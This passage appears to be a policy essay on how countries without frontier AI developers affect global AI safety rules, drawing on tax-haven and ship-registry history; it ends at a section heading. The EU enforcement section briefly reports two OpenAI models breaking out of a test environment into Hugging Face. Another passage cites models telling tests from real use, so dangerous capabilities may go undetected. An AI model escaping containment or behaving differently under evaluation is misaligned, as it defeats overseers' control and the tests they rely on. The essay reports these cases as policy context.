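# How rule-taking countries strengthen or weaken global safety norms for frontier AI

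## What rule-taking countries are and how they could affect AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers make these models, mostly in the United States and China. The United States, the European Union and China write most of the rules that change how those developers behave. Other governments mostly adopt, adapt or ignore those rules. These rule-taking countries, which make up the large majority of the world's states, lack the market, the developers or the supply-chain position to set their own terms.

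How much rule-taking countries' choices matter for safety is not obvious, because there are arguments on both sides and each argument holds for only some risks. A dangerous model could in principle come from anywhere, which suggests that one careless country can undo the care of all the others. But hardly any rule-taking country has a laboratory or a data center that could produce such a model, which suggests that its laws are close to irrelevant.

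### Rule-making and rule-taking as matters of degree

A rough way to tell rule-making countries from rule-taking ones is to ask whether any frontier developer would act differently if the government changed its AI rules. Developers would respond to a change in EU rules because they want to sell to the bloc's roughly 450 million people. They would respond to changes in the United States and China because courts and officials there have authority over the developers based in each country. They almost certainly wouldn't respond to a change in Kenya or Uruguay. The answer depends on which rule changes, though, so one country can make rules in one area and take them in another.

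The Netherlands is the clearest case. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government helps decide, through export licences, who can manufacture AI chips. It has used this power under heavy American pressure, so even control of a chokepoint does not bring full independence. The same government applies an EU law on the testing of AI models that it helped to negotiate but could not have imposed alone. The United Arab Emirates is in a similarly mixed position. Its state-backed investment firm MGX was among the first equity funders of Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, and an investor of that size can attach conditions to its money. But the Emirates need American permission to import the chips and have no evident influence over how OpenAI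 tests its models.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls countries in this middle position "technological swing states". They have substantial technical and political capacity but cannot force the whole system to follow their rules. Their leverage may come from research strength, a place in the chip supply chain, infrastructure such as submarine cables and data centers, or a voice in standards bodies. Tran follows three of them. South Korea delays and hedges, as when the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and 2023 and South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese plants. Singapore aligns selectively, working with rival powers on separate tasks. It also publishes governance templates that industry groups adopt, which in Tran's view makes it "a rule-shaper rather than a rule-taker". India reframes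 the debate, as when it pushed development and inclusion up the agenda at the 2023 G20 summit.

These are real forms of influence, but the Korean waivers loosened an export control for commercial reasons, and the evidence on Singapore and India concerns frameworks and summit language. Tran does not trace either of the latter to a change in what a frontier developer tests, withholds or reports, and disclaims any fully specified causal theory. The label therefore identifies countries that might have leverage over frontier safety, without showing that they have used it.

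### The safety regime in December 2026

The safety regime consists of the laws, voluntary commitments, standards, evaluations and export rules that constrain frontier AI. How much a rule-taking country can weaken or reinforce it depends on how much of it exists.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents and access to a model, evaluate it, order corrective measures, and require a provider to take it off the market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models with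 "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

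The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, have been delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, though these concern how people use AI more than frontier models themselves.

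In the United States, the binding rules come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, as *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out; its newer audit laws credential and register auditors but do not require developers to hire one. The state laws may not survive in their present form. A Justice Department task force is targeting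 California's, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. The draft had not become law by early December.

At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines, which followed in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee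 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI evaluation center have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

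China's rules bind developers, but mostly on subjects other than frontier risks. Tran describes a system of central monitoring, algorithm filing and security assessments under the Cyberspace Administration. Labelling of AI-generated content and sector-specific rules drove enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The Chinese government has signalled more about frontier risks than it has legislated. In September it published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). The earlier versions were guidance, not law. The same month, the minister of state security called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). China is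 also preparing standards that cover development through deployment, with no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

All this rests on the companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. They also warned that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A rule-taking country that relies on tests done in California or London is exposed to any risks those tests miss.

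### Five roles for a rule-taking country

A country without frontier developers can still affect frontier AI in several ways, and its government often uses more than one at once.

| Role | What the country does | How this could weaken safety | How this could strengthen safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven | Attracts foreign activity with laxer rules or weaker enforcement | Developers escape rules they would otherwise face, and stricter countries relax theirs in response | By refusing the business, the country makes threats to relocate less credible |
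| Host | Has data centers on its soil, whoever owns or operates them | Poor security exposes models to theft | Officials can inspect the site and set security conditions |
| Conduit | Lets chips, rented computing power or money pass through to others | Buyers get around export controls | Customs officers and cloud firms check who the final user is |
| Adopter | Copies a rule-making jurisdiction's law | A law without staff gives false comfort | More of the world market comes under one standard |
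| Signatory | Signs declarations and joins international bodies | Drafters water down the text to win more signatures | Wide support makes it costlier for others to stay outside |

A country is a host if it attracts data centers with cheap electricity, available land and state money while enforcing every rule its partners ask for. It becomes a haven only if it also uses lax rules or enforcement to attract them. Signatories have a role beyond attending summits like those at Bletchley Park and Paris. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues included nominees from Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda, although it gave only technical feedback.

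### Regulatory arbitrage and the Brussels effect

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or its legal home, to a place with laxer rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. The fear is that one country demands strict testing, a developer moves to another that does not, and the first country relaxes its demands after losing the investment. If enough governments respond this way, standards fall everywhere, even in countries that no developer has left.

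Marwala gives no example of a frontier developer that has made such a move. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI startups said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad because of the EU's AI Act. That is some evidence of a motive, but the respondents were startups, the law was not yet final, and considering a move does not commit a company to making one.

There are also three reasons to expect less arbitrage than the coastal analogy implies. First, the developer has to be able to move the activity, and research staff, a power supply and a stock of controlled chips are much harder to move than a registered office. Second, the saving has to exceed the cost of moving, and there is little to save where the home rules consist largely of disclosure and voluntary pledges. The problem may be small now because safety rules are thin, and it could grow quickly, since havens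 become more attractive as other countries become stricter. Third, moving has to free the developer from the rules. The EU's rules still apply to providers outside the Union if they offer AI systems on the European market or if people use their systems' outputs there. A developer that moved its headquarters to Dubai would still have to comply with EU rules for every model it sold in Paris. The EU would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company trained and used only in-house, outside the Union.

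This reach is part of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, the spread of a large market's rules abroad. In its first form, a company that must meet the EU standard to sell in Europe meets it everywhere, because that is cheaper than running two versions of its product. In its second form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. Similarly, Ziosi credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

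In Bradford's account, the first form depends on several conditions, and two of them look uncertain for frontier AI. The regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and a unit of 36 people is small for that task. The firm must also find it hard to divide its product by region. This is true of some safety work. A developer trains a model once, and if it tests that model for dangerous capabilities to comply with EU rules, users in Jakarta benefit even if their government does nothing. But developers can easily make different release decisions for different regions. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and released them elsewhere. A rule-taker therefore gets most of the benefit of rules on work that is hard to divide, such as testing, without copying them, and copying them adds little. Copying rules that are easier to apply region by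 region, such as conditions on release, could matter, provided that the country's market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying.

### How individual efforts add up

Whether one lax country matters depends on how countries' efforts combine to keep everyone safe. The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the basic cases in 1983. His best-known example illustrates the weakest-link case. Each citizen of a circular island owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful citizen determines how well everyone is protected. The best-shot case is the opposite extreme, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and a single hit is enough. The ordinary case falls between the two, with each contribution adding to the total.

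Scott Barrett applied these categories to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. Smallpox endangered every country until transmission stopped in the last one, Somalia, in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, and cutting greenhouse gases takes the aggregate effort of many countries. Barrett also distinguished mutual restraint, where safety comes from everyone refraining from something, and coordination, where countries gain from using the same standard.

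Suppose five countries score 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 for safety effort, and the fifth has 1% of the world's frontier AI activity. The table shows the resulting level of safety under four ways of combining their efforts, before and after the fifth country raises its effort to 9.

| How efforts combine | Safety now | Safety if the fifth country rises to 9 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (the minimum) | 2 | 9 | 7 |
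| Simple average | 7.6 | 9 | 1.4 |
| Average weighted by frontier activity | 8.93 | 9 | 0.07 |
| Best shot (the maximum) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The same reform by the same country improves safety a hundred times more in the weakest-link case than in the weighted one. In the weakest-link case, the four careful countries can help only by changing what the fifth does.

The weighted average treats each country's share of frontier activity as fixed, but a haven aims to increase its share. If lax rules drew 20% of frontier activity to the fifth country, safety would drop from 8.93 to 7.6. Even if no developer moved, safety would fall to 6.95 if the four careful countries cut their effort from 9 to 7 for fear that some would. Relocation alone would do that much damage only if the fifth country attracted about 29% of the world's frontier activity, so on these invented numbers, the threat of leaving does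 more harm than a substantial amount of actual leaving.

Among frontier risks, openly released weights most closely resemble the sea wall. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards away. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards are dependable only while the developer controls the model, so one careless release exposes every country, however strict its own law. A permissive law leaves a gap in the wall only once the country has a developer capable of building such a model. Theft adds some countries to the wall, because a thief needs only the least secure data center that holds a copy, and that data center may be in a country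 that has never developed a model of its own.

A training run that needs a very large cluster of scarce chips is closer to the weighted-average case. Few sites can support one, and a country without such a site has a weight near zero, whatever laws it passes. Attention should therefore go to the few host countries and to the routes through which chips might reach a new site.

Other parts of the problem follow different patterns. Incident reporting is additive, since each country that collects reports adds some coverage. Developing methods for evaluating models is closer to a best-shot problem, because if one institute finds a reliable test, everyone can use it, and that institute could be in a small country. An agreement to slow development would be a case of mutual restraint among those able to build frontier models.

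*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* rates nine policy areas by cross-border harm, scope for arbitrage, uneven government capacity and the need for compatible rules. It finds strong benefits from international governance for oversight of compute providers, model evaluations and incident monitoring, and lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. Governments fight hard over chips, but international governance may add less there because a few states already control the chokepoints and can act without the others.

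None of these classifications is permanent. As hardware improves and training methods become more efficient, a capability that once required a scarce computing cluster can be developed on a modest one. The risk from that capability then shifts from the weighted case toward the weakest-link case, and countries that previously had no role in containing it need to maintain safeguards of their own.

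## Tax havens: why small countries undercut and what reduced the gain

Tax havens are the best-measured case of regulatory arbitrage. Economists have decades of data on what small countries gained by undercutting larger ones, what the larger ones lost, and where the money went when governments tried to stop the undercutting. Havens have mainly offered low tax rates, which attract the profits of multinational companies, and bank secrecy, which attracts individuals who don't declare their savings, and governments needed a different remedy for each.

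### How a company books profit in a low-tax country

A multinational is legally a group of separate companies, each of which pays tax on its own profit in the country where it is resident. The group sets the prices these companies charge one another. Tax law requires those prices to match what unrelated companies would charge, but nobody sells a group's own brand or algorithm on an open market, so the tax office often has no price to compare them with.

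Suppose a software group earns 100 from customers in a country with a 25% tax rate and spends 60 on staff and offices there. It pays 10 in tax on its profit of 40. The group then sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% rate and transfers the software rights to it early, while they still look cheap. The operating company pays the subsidiary a royalty of 30 a year to use the software. The royalty is a deductible cost, so taxable profit at home falls from 40 to 10 and the tax on it falls to 2.5. The subsidiary pays 1.5 on the royalty. The group's total tax falls from 10 to 4, although its programmers and customers have not moved.

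*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes two other methods of shifting profit besides moving intangible assets in this way. A group can have its companies in high-tax countries buy from the haven subsidiary at inflated prices and sell to it at low ones. The haven subsidiary can also lend money to those companies, which then deduct the interest. Lending is the least important of the three methods in most havens and accounts for about 15% of shifted profit.

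### Why small countries undercut

Suppose a haven with a domestic tax base of 1 unit cuts its rate from 25% to 5% and attracts 20 units of foreign profit. Its revenue rises from 0.25 to 1.05, which is 5% of 21. Without the foreign profit, its revenue would have fallen to 0.05. The large country that used to tax those 20 units at 25% loses 5. The haven therefore gains 0.8, or 16 cents for every dollar the large country loses, and companies keep the rest.

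The haven needed only 4 units of foreign profit to break even on the tax cut. A country with a domestic base of 100 would need 400, because it would lose 20 in revenue from its own firms. The same cut therefore costs a large country far more than a small one.

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two countries that each set a sales tax with the other's rate in mind. Shoppers can cross the border, and each government wants as much revenue as possible. For example, a large country might have 10 million shoppers and a small one 1 million, each buying one item. For shoppers in the large country, the cost of crossing the border is spread evenly between zero and €10. If the large country charges €7 and the small one €4, the 3 million people who can cross for less than €3 do so. The small country collects €4 from each of 4 million buyers, or €16 million, and the large one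 collects €7 from each of 7 million, or €49 million. Neither can raise more revenue by changing its rate alone.

If the two countries agree on a common rate, nobody crosses the border to shop, and the small country can tax only its own million shoppers. Even at €7, its revenue falls from €16 million to €7 million. If both countries must instead charge at least €5, the small one charges exactly that, and the large one can raise its rate to €7.50, with 2.5 million people still crossing. The small country then collects €17.5 million and the large one about €56 million, so both are better off. Kanbur and Keen proved that both countries gain from any minimum between their original rates, and that the small country loses from any common rate in that range. Full cooperation can be harder to sustain. *A Note on Kanbur and Keen* (Verdonck, 2004) points out that the rates that are best for the two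 countries together may leave the small one worse off unless the large one compensates it.

Real havens gain more than tax revenue, since foreign business also brings fees and jobs for lawyers, accountants and bankers. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the offshore laws of 48 havens through the twentieth century and found that becoming a haven raised GDP per head. Countries became havens when foreign demand for offshore services rose, and they updated their laws when competitors did, often copying one another's legal devices. Dhammika Dharmapala and James Hines found in 2009 that well-governed small countries were much more likely to become havens than badly governed ones, presumably because companies want reliable courts where they keep their money.

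### How much profit moves, and whether it does harm

Companies don't publish how much profit they shift, so Tørsløv and colleagues inferred it by comparing the pre-tax profit that foreign-owned and local firms in each haven made per dollar of wages. They treated the foreign firms' excess as shifted profit. In Ireland in 2015, local firms made about 68 cents per dollar of wages and foreign firms made $8. In high-tax countries, foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones. Across 41 havens, the excess came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profit multinationals made outside their home countries.

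The method assumes that foreign firms would otherwise be about as profitable as local ones, but they may be larger, more productive or better equipped. When Tørsløv and colleagues allowed for such differences and for gaps in the data, the share ranged from 22% to 43%. Their separate estimate, based on unusually large service and interest payments into havens, was $646 billion. Research doesn't explain the excess either, since only 8% of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014.

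The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion. It compared the practice to rich New Yorkers moving to Florida. The objection is partly right about the label, since the list of havens includes Belgium and the Netherlands and much of what companies do there is legal. But New Yorkers who move to Florida live there, whereas most of the profit, judging by the payroll figures, seems to have arrived without the people or equipment that would normally produce it.

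High-tax EU countries lost the most, about 20% of their corporate profits, against 10% for the United States and 5% for developing countries. Yet the shifted profit was only about 5% of all corporate profit in the world. Governments may lose more by cutting their own tax rates in response, because a lower rate applies to every company, including those that would never have left. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, but tax competition is only one reason for that fall, and nobody has cleanly separated the havens' share of it.

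Some economists think havens do limited harm or even some good. A government might want to tax mobile multinationals lightly, so that they keep investing, and charge a higher rate to firms that can't leave, but openly setting two rates is politically awkward. Qing Hong and Michael Smart argued in 2010 that havens let a government charge two rates indirectly, because only multinationals can use them to lower their tax bills. Mihir Desai, Fritz Foley and Hines reported in 2006 that American multinationals' use of havens was associated with more activity in nearby high-tax countries, which fits the idea that havens make high taxes bearable for mobile firms.

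This defense depends on how much real investment the discount keeps in place. The large country gives up some tax to keep jobs if a factory would otherwise have closed, but it only loses tax if the company would have stayed anyway. Firms that use havens may also have been expanding for other reasons, which makes the link that Desai and colleagues found weaker evidence for the defense. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) reviewed this debate in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* and found no consensus on the effects of corporate havens. The defense also doesn't extend to secret bank accounts, whose owners are breaking the law at home.

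### Treaties moved deposits to other havens

In April 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, the G20 governments threatened sanctions against havens that kept bank information from foreign tax offices. To satisfy them, a haven had to sign at least 12 treaties to exchange this information. Within five days, every haven had promised to do so. By the end of the year, havens had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

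The treaties were weak because a tax office could ask only about a named person it already had grounds to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which counted toward the 12 but helped no one collect tax.

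Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential central-bank data on cross-border deposits, such as how much French residents held in Switzerland, for each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared the change in deposits after each treaty with the change between pairs of countries that had not signed one. A treaty cut deposits by about 11%. Many of these accounts belong to companies, which had little reason to react. If tax evaders held about half the money and only they reacted, their deposits fell by roughly 22%.

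Most of that money didn't go home. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by an average of 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, and didn't rise in those that did. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. In Switzerland, where Johannesen and Zucman could check whether evaders had started declaring money they kept abroad, treaties had no detectable effect on how much interest people declared. The data exclude shares and bonds, which make up most of the foreign wealth in Swiss banks, so the total response could have been larger or smaller.

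### Why the last haven is the hardest to persuade

Cyprus's gain suggests a problem with approaching havens one at a time. When one haven gives in, business moves to those that have not, so persuading them costs more. Elsayyad and Konrad modeled this with one large country, which offers to pay havens to close, and two havens, which charge investors a fee for secrecy. In the model, some investors never go abroad, some use only the haven they know, and some use whichever is cheaper.

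Suppose investors hold 100 units of capital. They will always keep 50 at home, move 10 only to haven A and 10 only to haven B, and move the other 30 to whichever haven is cheaper. The tax at home is 20%, so neither haven can attract capital if it charges more than that. While both havens are open, they cut fees to compete for the 30 mobile units, and in equilibrium each earns an average of 2, the same as if it charged 20% on only its own 10 units. If A closes, B has no competitor, so it can charge 20% on its own 10 units and the 30 mobile ones and earn 8.

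A would therefore close for a payment of 2, but B would then want 8, for a total of 10. In this example, closing both havens is always worth less than 10 to the large country, however badly it needs the revenue, so it would do better not to start. Stopping after A closes is also worse than leaving both open, because investors then pay higher fees to B while the extra tax revenue only covers the payment to A.

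The large country can avoid this problem by offering each haven 2 on condition that both accept. If either refuses, neither is paid and both stay open, so B can't gain a monopoly by refusing. The total cost falls from 10 to 4. Elsayyad and Konrad also found that a country that must deal with havens one at a time should start with the largest, but the actual treaties mostly involved smaller ones.

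The model has two havens and assumes they are paid to cooperate, whereas the G20 used threats, so its numbers can't be used to estimate the cost of a real campaign. A joint offer also works only if the havens believe payment will be withheld if even one of them refuses. But the model shows why a haven might rationally cooperate less as a campaign succeeds, and Johannesen and Zucman's data show deposits moving in the direction the model implies.

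### Automatic exchange of bank information

The Common Reporting Standard, which governments agreed on in 2014, did more to reduce bank secrecy than the earlier remedy. Banks now identify which accounts belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax office every year. That office sends the data to the owner's home country, which no longer has to suspect or even name a taxpayer to get it. More than 100 jurisdictions have joined, including nearly all the well-known havens, so evaders have far fewer places to move their money.

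The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, from the EU Tax Observatory, a research center in Paris, estimated the effect. Households still held financial wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP in havens, much as they had a decade earlier. But they now hid only about a quarter of it from tax offices, down from most of it, so this kind of evasion had fallen by a factor of about three. The havens kept much of their business after losing the secrecy it was thought to depend on. The standard still doesn't cover real estate held directly, and the United States has not joined it. American law instead requires foreign banks to report on American clients, and the United States sends back less information than it receives.

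### How the 15% minimum tax changes the calculation

Reporting does nothing about corporate profit shifting, which companies mostly do openly. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, defined as those with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a country taxes these profits at less than 15%, the rules, known as Pillar Two, let other countries collect the difference, but they don't force any country to raise its rate.

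A group works out its effective tax rate separately for each country where it operates. If the rate in one country is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax:

Top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × profit in that country

The formula exempts some profit, based on local wages and equipment, so a country can still use low taxes to attract real factories. The haven can collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it.

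In the earlier example, the haven charges 5% on 20 units of foreign profit, so the top-up is 10% of 20, or 2. The table is based on three assumptions: the large country is also home to the parent companies, all 20 units stay in the haven after the minimum tax takes effect, and the haven's own firms are too small to owe a top-up.

| Situation | Tax on the 20 units | Haven's total revenue | Large country's revenue from the 20 units |
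|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries charge 25%; no profit moves | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Haven cuts to 5%; no minimum tax | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Minimum tax; parent's country collects the top-up | 3 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Minimum tax; haven collects the top-up | 3 | 3.05 | 0 |

Under the 15% minimum tax, companies pay 3 on a profit of 20 even if the haven's own rate is lower. A rate of 5% therefore attracts them no more than a rate of 15% would, and a haven that declines to collect the top-up gives 2 in revenue to the large country and gets nothing in return. The haven can still attract profit by charging 15% when the large country charges 25%, but companies that book their profit there now save 2, half of what they saved before the minimum tax.

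This rule largely avoids the last-haven problem, in which each haven that gave in to the treaties made refusal more profitable for the rest. A haven gains nothing by refusing the minimum tax, because other governments can act without its consent.

The haven may even come out ahead if it collects the top-up, because it could lose two-thirds of the foreign profit and still raise as much as before. Early evidence is consistent with this. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects Financial Times reporting from October 2026 that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large windfalls. Charles Parkinson, who leads Guernsey's Treasury, said that fewer than 10% of multinationals there were leaving because of the increase. His figure is a share of companies, not profits, and he has reason to sound confident. John Vella, a tax specialist at Oxford, thinks companies are waiting to see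 how the rules settle. Windfalls also don't prove that the tax works as intended. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues that the better test is whether multinationals pay more overall and have less reason to shift profits.

The minimum tax rules don't cover smaller companies. Haufler and Kato (2024) point out in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* that a haven can therefore charge large firms the minimum and keep a lower rate for small ones.

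### The exemption for American companies

A larger gap opened in 2026, when groups with an American parent became exempt from both the parent-country rule and the backstop. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the United States had threatened retaliatory taxes on foreign investors under a proposal known as Section 899. The G7 governments agreed to the exemption in June 2025, and on 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the wider tax forum accepted a package that put it into effect for financial years starting in 2026 or later. The justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems meet certain conditions, including a minimum rate, but in January only the United States qualified.

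American groups still have to pay a top-up that the haven itself collects. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects these domestic top-ups to become the main way of enforcing the minimum tax. For American groups, the international rules therefore depend on the haven's cooperation again. If the 20 units in the example belonged to an American company and the haven abolished its domestic top-up, the company would owe the haven 1, and no other country could use the global rules to raise the total to 3. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

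Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that about half of all shifted profit belongs to groups with American parents, so the exemption affects a large part of the problem. Havens have a reason not to exploit it, because if they abolished the top-up for all multinationals, they would lose the revenue it raises from non-American ones. That loss would be much smaller for a haven that specializes in American companies.

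### What this predicts about small states

A small country has a strong reason to undercut when it has little of an activity at home and foreigners can move that activity there cheaply. Royalties and bank deposits fit this description well because companies and savers can move them with paperwork, and a ship's registration is similar. Undercutting should attract much less business when people and equipment have to move too.

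Small states are also likely to resist identical rules more than minimum ones. In Kanbur and Keen's model, an identical rate takes away their only advantage, while a minimum rate leaves them some of it and lets them earn more from each customer. A small state that rejects identical rules may therefore still accept a minimum, particularly if it keeps the extra revenue.

Promises from small states are weak evidence that their behavior will change. When the G20 threatened tax havens, they signed treaties within months, but many chose the partners that would cost them least. Separate deals will tend to leave the most valuable business to the last country to sign. Havens gave up more when most of their competitors had to act at the same time, or when another government could collect any tax they didn't. The second kind of pressure lasts only as long as large countries keep applying it, and the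 United States insisted on the biggest exception to the minimum tax so far.

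## Flags of convenience: how open ship registries both weakened and completed safety rules

A shipowner can change a ship's nationality by filing paperwork. Small countries have sold registration to foreign owners for about a century, often with looser rules than the owners faced at home. But a ship has to enter a port to unload, and officials there can board it whatever flag it flies. Large trading countries have used this access to raise standards in registries they don't control.

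### What a flag state has to do

Every merchant ship must register in a country, known as its flag state, which has almost exclusive authority over it on the high seas. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to keep a register, have qualified surveyors inspect its ships, make sure the officers are competent, investigate serious accidents, and control safety and working conditions on board. If the flag state neglects this work, no international body can take over. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency where governments negotiate shipping treaties, can't enforce them. When a ship breaks a rule in international waters, only the flag state can impose a penalty, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

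The Law of the Sea convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. In 1986 governments agreed on a treaty that would have tightened the link, but it never took effect because it needed ratification by 40 countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other countries can't treat a registration as invalid just because the link is weak. A country can therefore charge a fee to register ships whose owners have never been there.

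Open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, accept ships owned by foreigners. Owners usually pay an annual fee based on the ship's size instead of a tax on its profits. They can also hire cheaper crews from anywhere, whereas many national registries require local seafarers. Some owners want to conceal who they are. American owners moved ships to Panama in the 1920s partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped found Liberia's registry in 1948. Few of a registry's staff need to be in the country itself. When the Marshall Islands began pressing for climate rules for shipping in 2015, a private firm in Virginia handled most of its registry's administration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

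On 1 January 2026, Liberia's registered fleet could carry 447 million tonnes, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a data page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together they had about 45% of the world's carrying capacity, and the top five registries, which include Singapore and Hong Kong, had 58%. Most of the ships' owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own 397 million tonnes of capacity, Chinese companies 377 million and Japanese companies 243 million.

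### Whether open registries had worse records

Two of the worst oil spills in European history came from Liberian-flagged tankers, the Torrey Canyon off Cornwall in 1967 and the Amoco Cadiz off Brittany in 1978. Liberia had one of the largest tanker fleets, so two disasters are weak evidence that its ships were less safe. But studies of that period generally found that open registries lost ships more often than traditional maritime countries did. Part of the gap may be due to the age and type of ships that open registries attracted.

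The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre tracked open registries' safety, environmental and labor standards in *Flagging Standards* (2006). New registries tended to start with low standards and few treaty commitments, then raised both once outsiders found ways to exclude badly run ships from something their owners wanted. DeSombre called this a race to the middle, because the open registries improved but did not catch up with the strictest national registries. Samuel Barrows described a similar shift in a 2009 chapter on shipping safety, "Racing to the Top … at Last".

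Much of the pressure on labor standards came from unions. The International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. It negotiates agreements that set minimum pay and conditions on individual ships, and dockworkers in some countries have refused to handle ships without one. These agreements improved conditions on many ships, but owners could satisfy the federation without any change in the flag state's law, so some registries' legal standards stayed low.

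Inspection records also point to improvement. Around 2000, European port officers detained a ship in roughly one inspection in ten. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 2.99%, even though officers were by then choosing ships by risk, which should have raised it. The rate has since risen to 4.18%, and the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) identifies no single cause.

The largest open registries now do well by the shipping industry's own measures. The International Chamber of Shipping scores flags on 19 criteria, including inspection results and treaty ratifications. The Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had at most one negative mark, according to Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The Chamber represents shipowners, who are the registries' customers, so its scores are weaker evidence than the detention figures.

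### How port state control works

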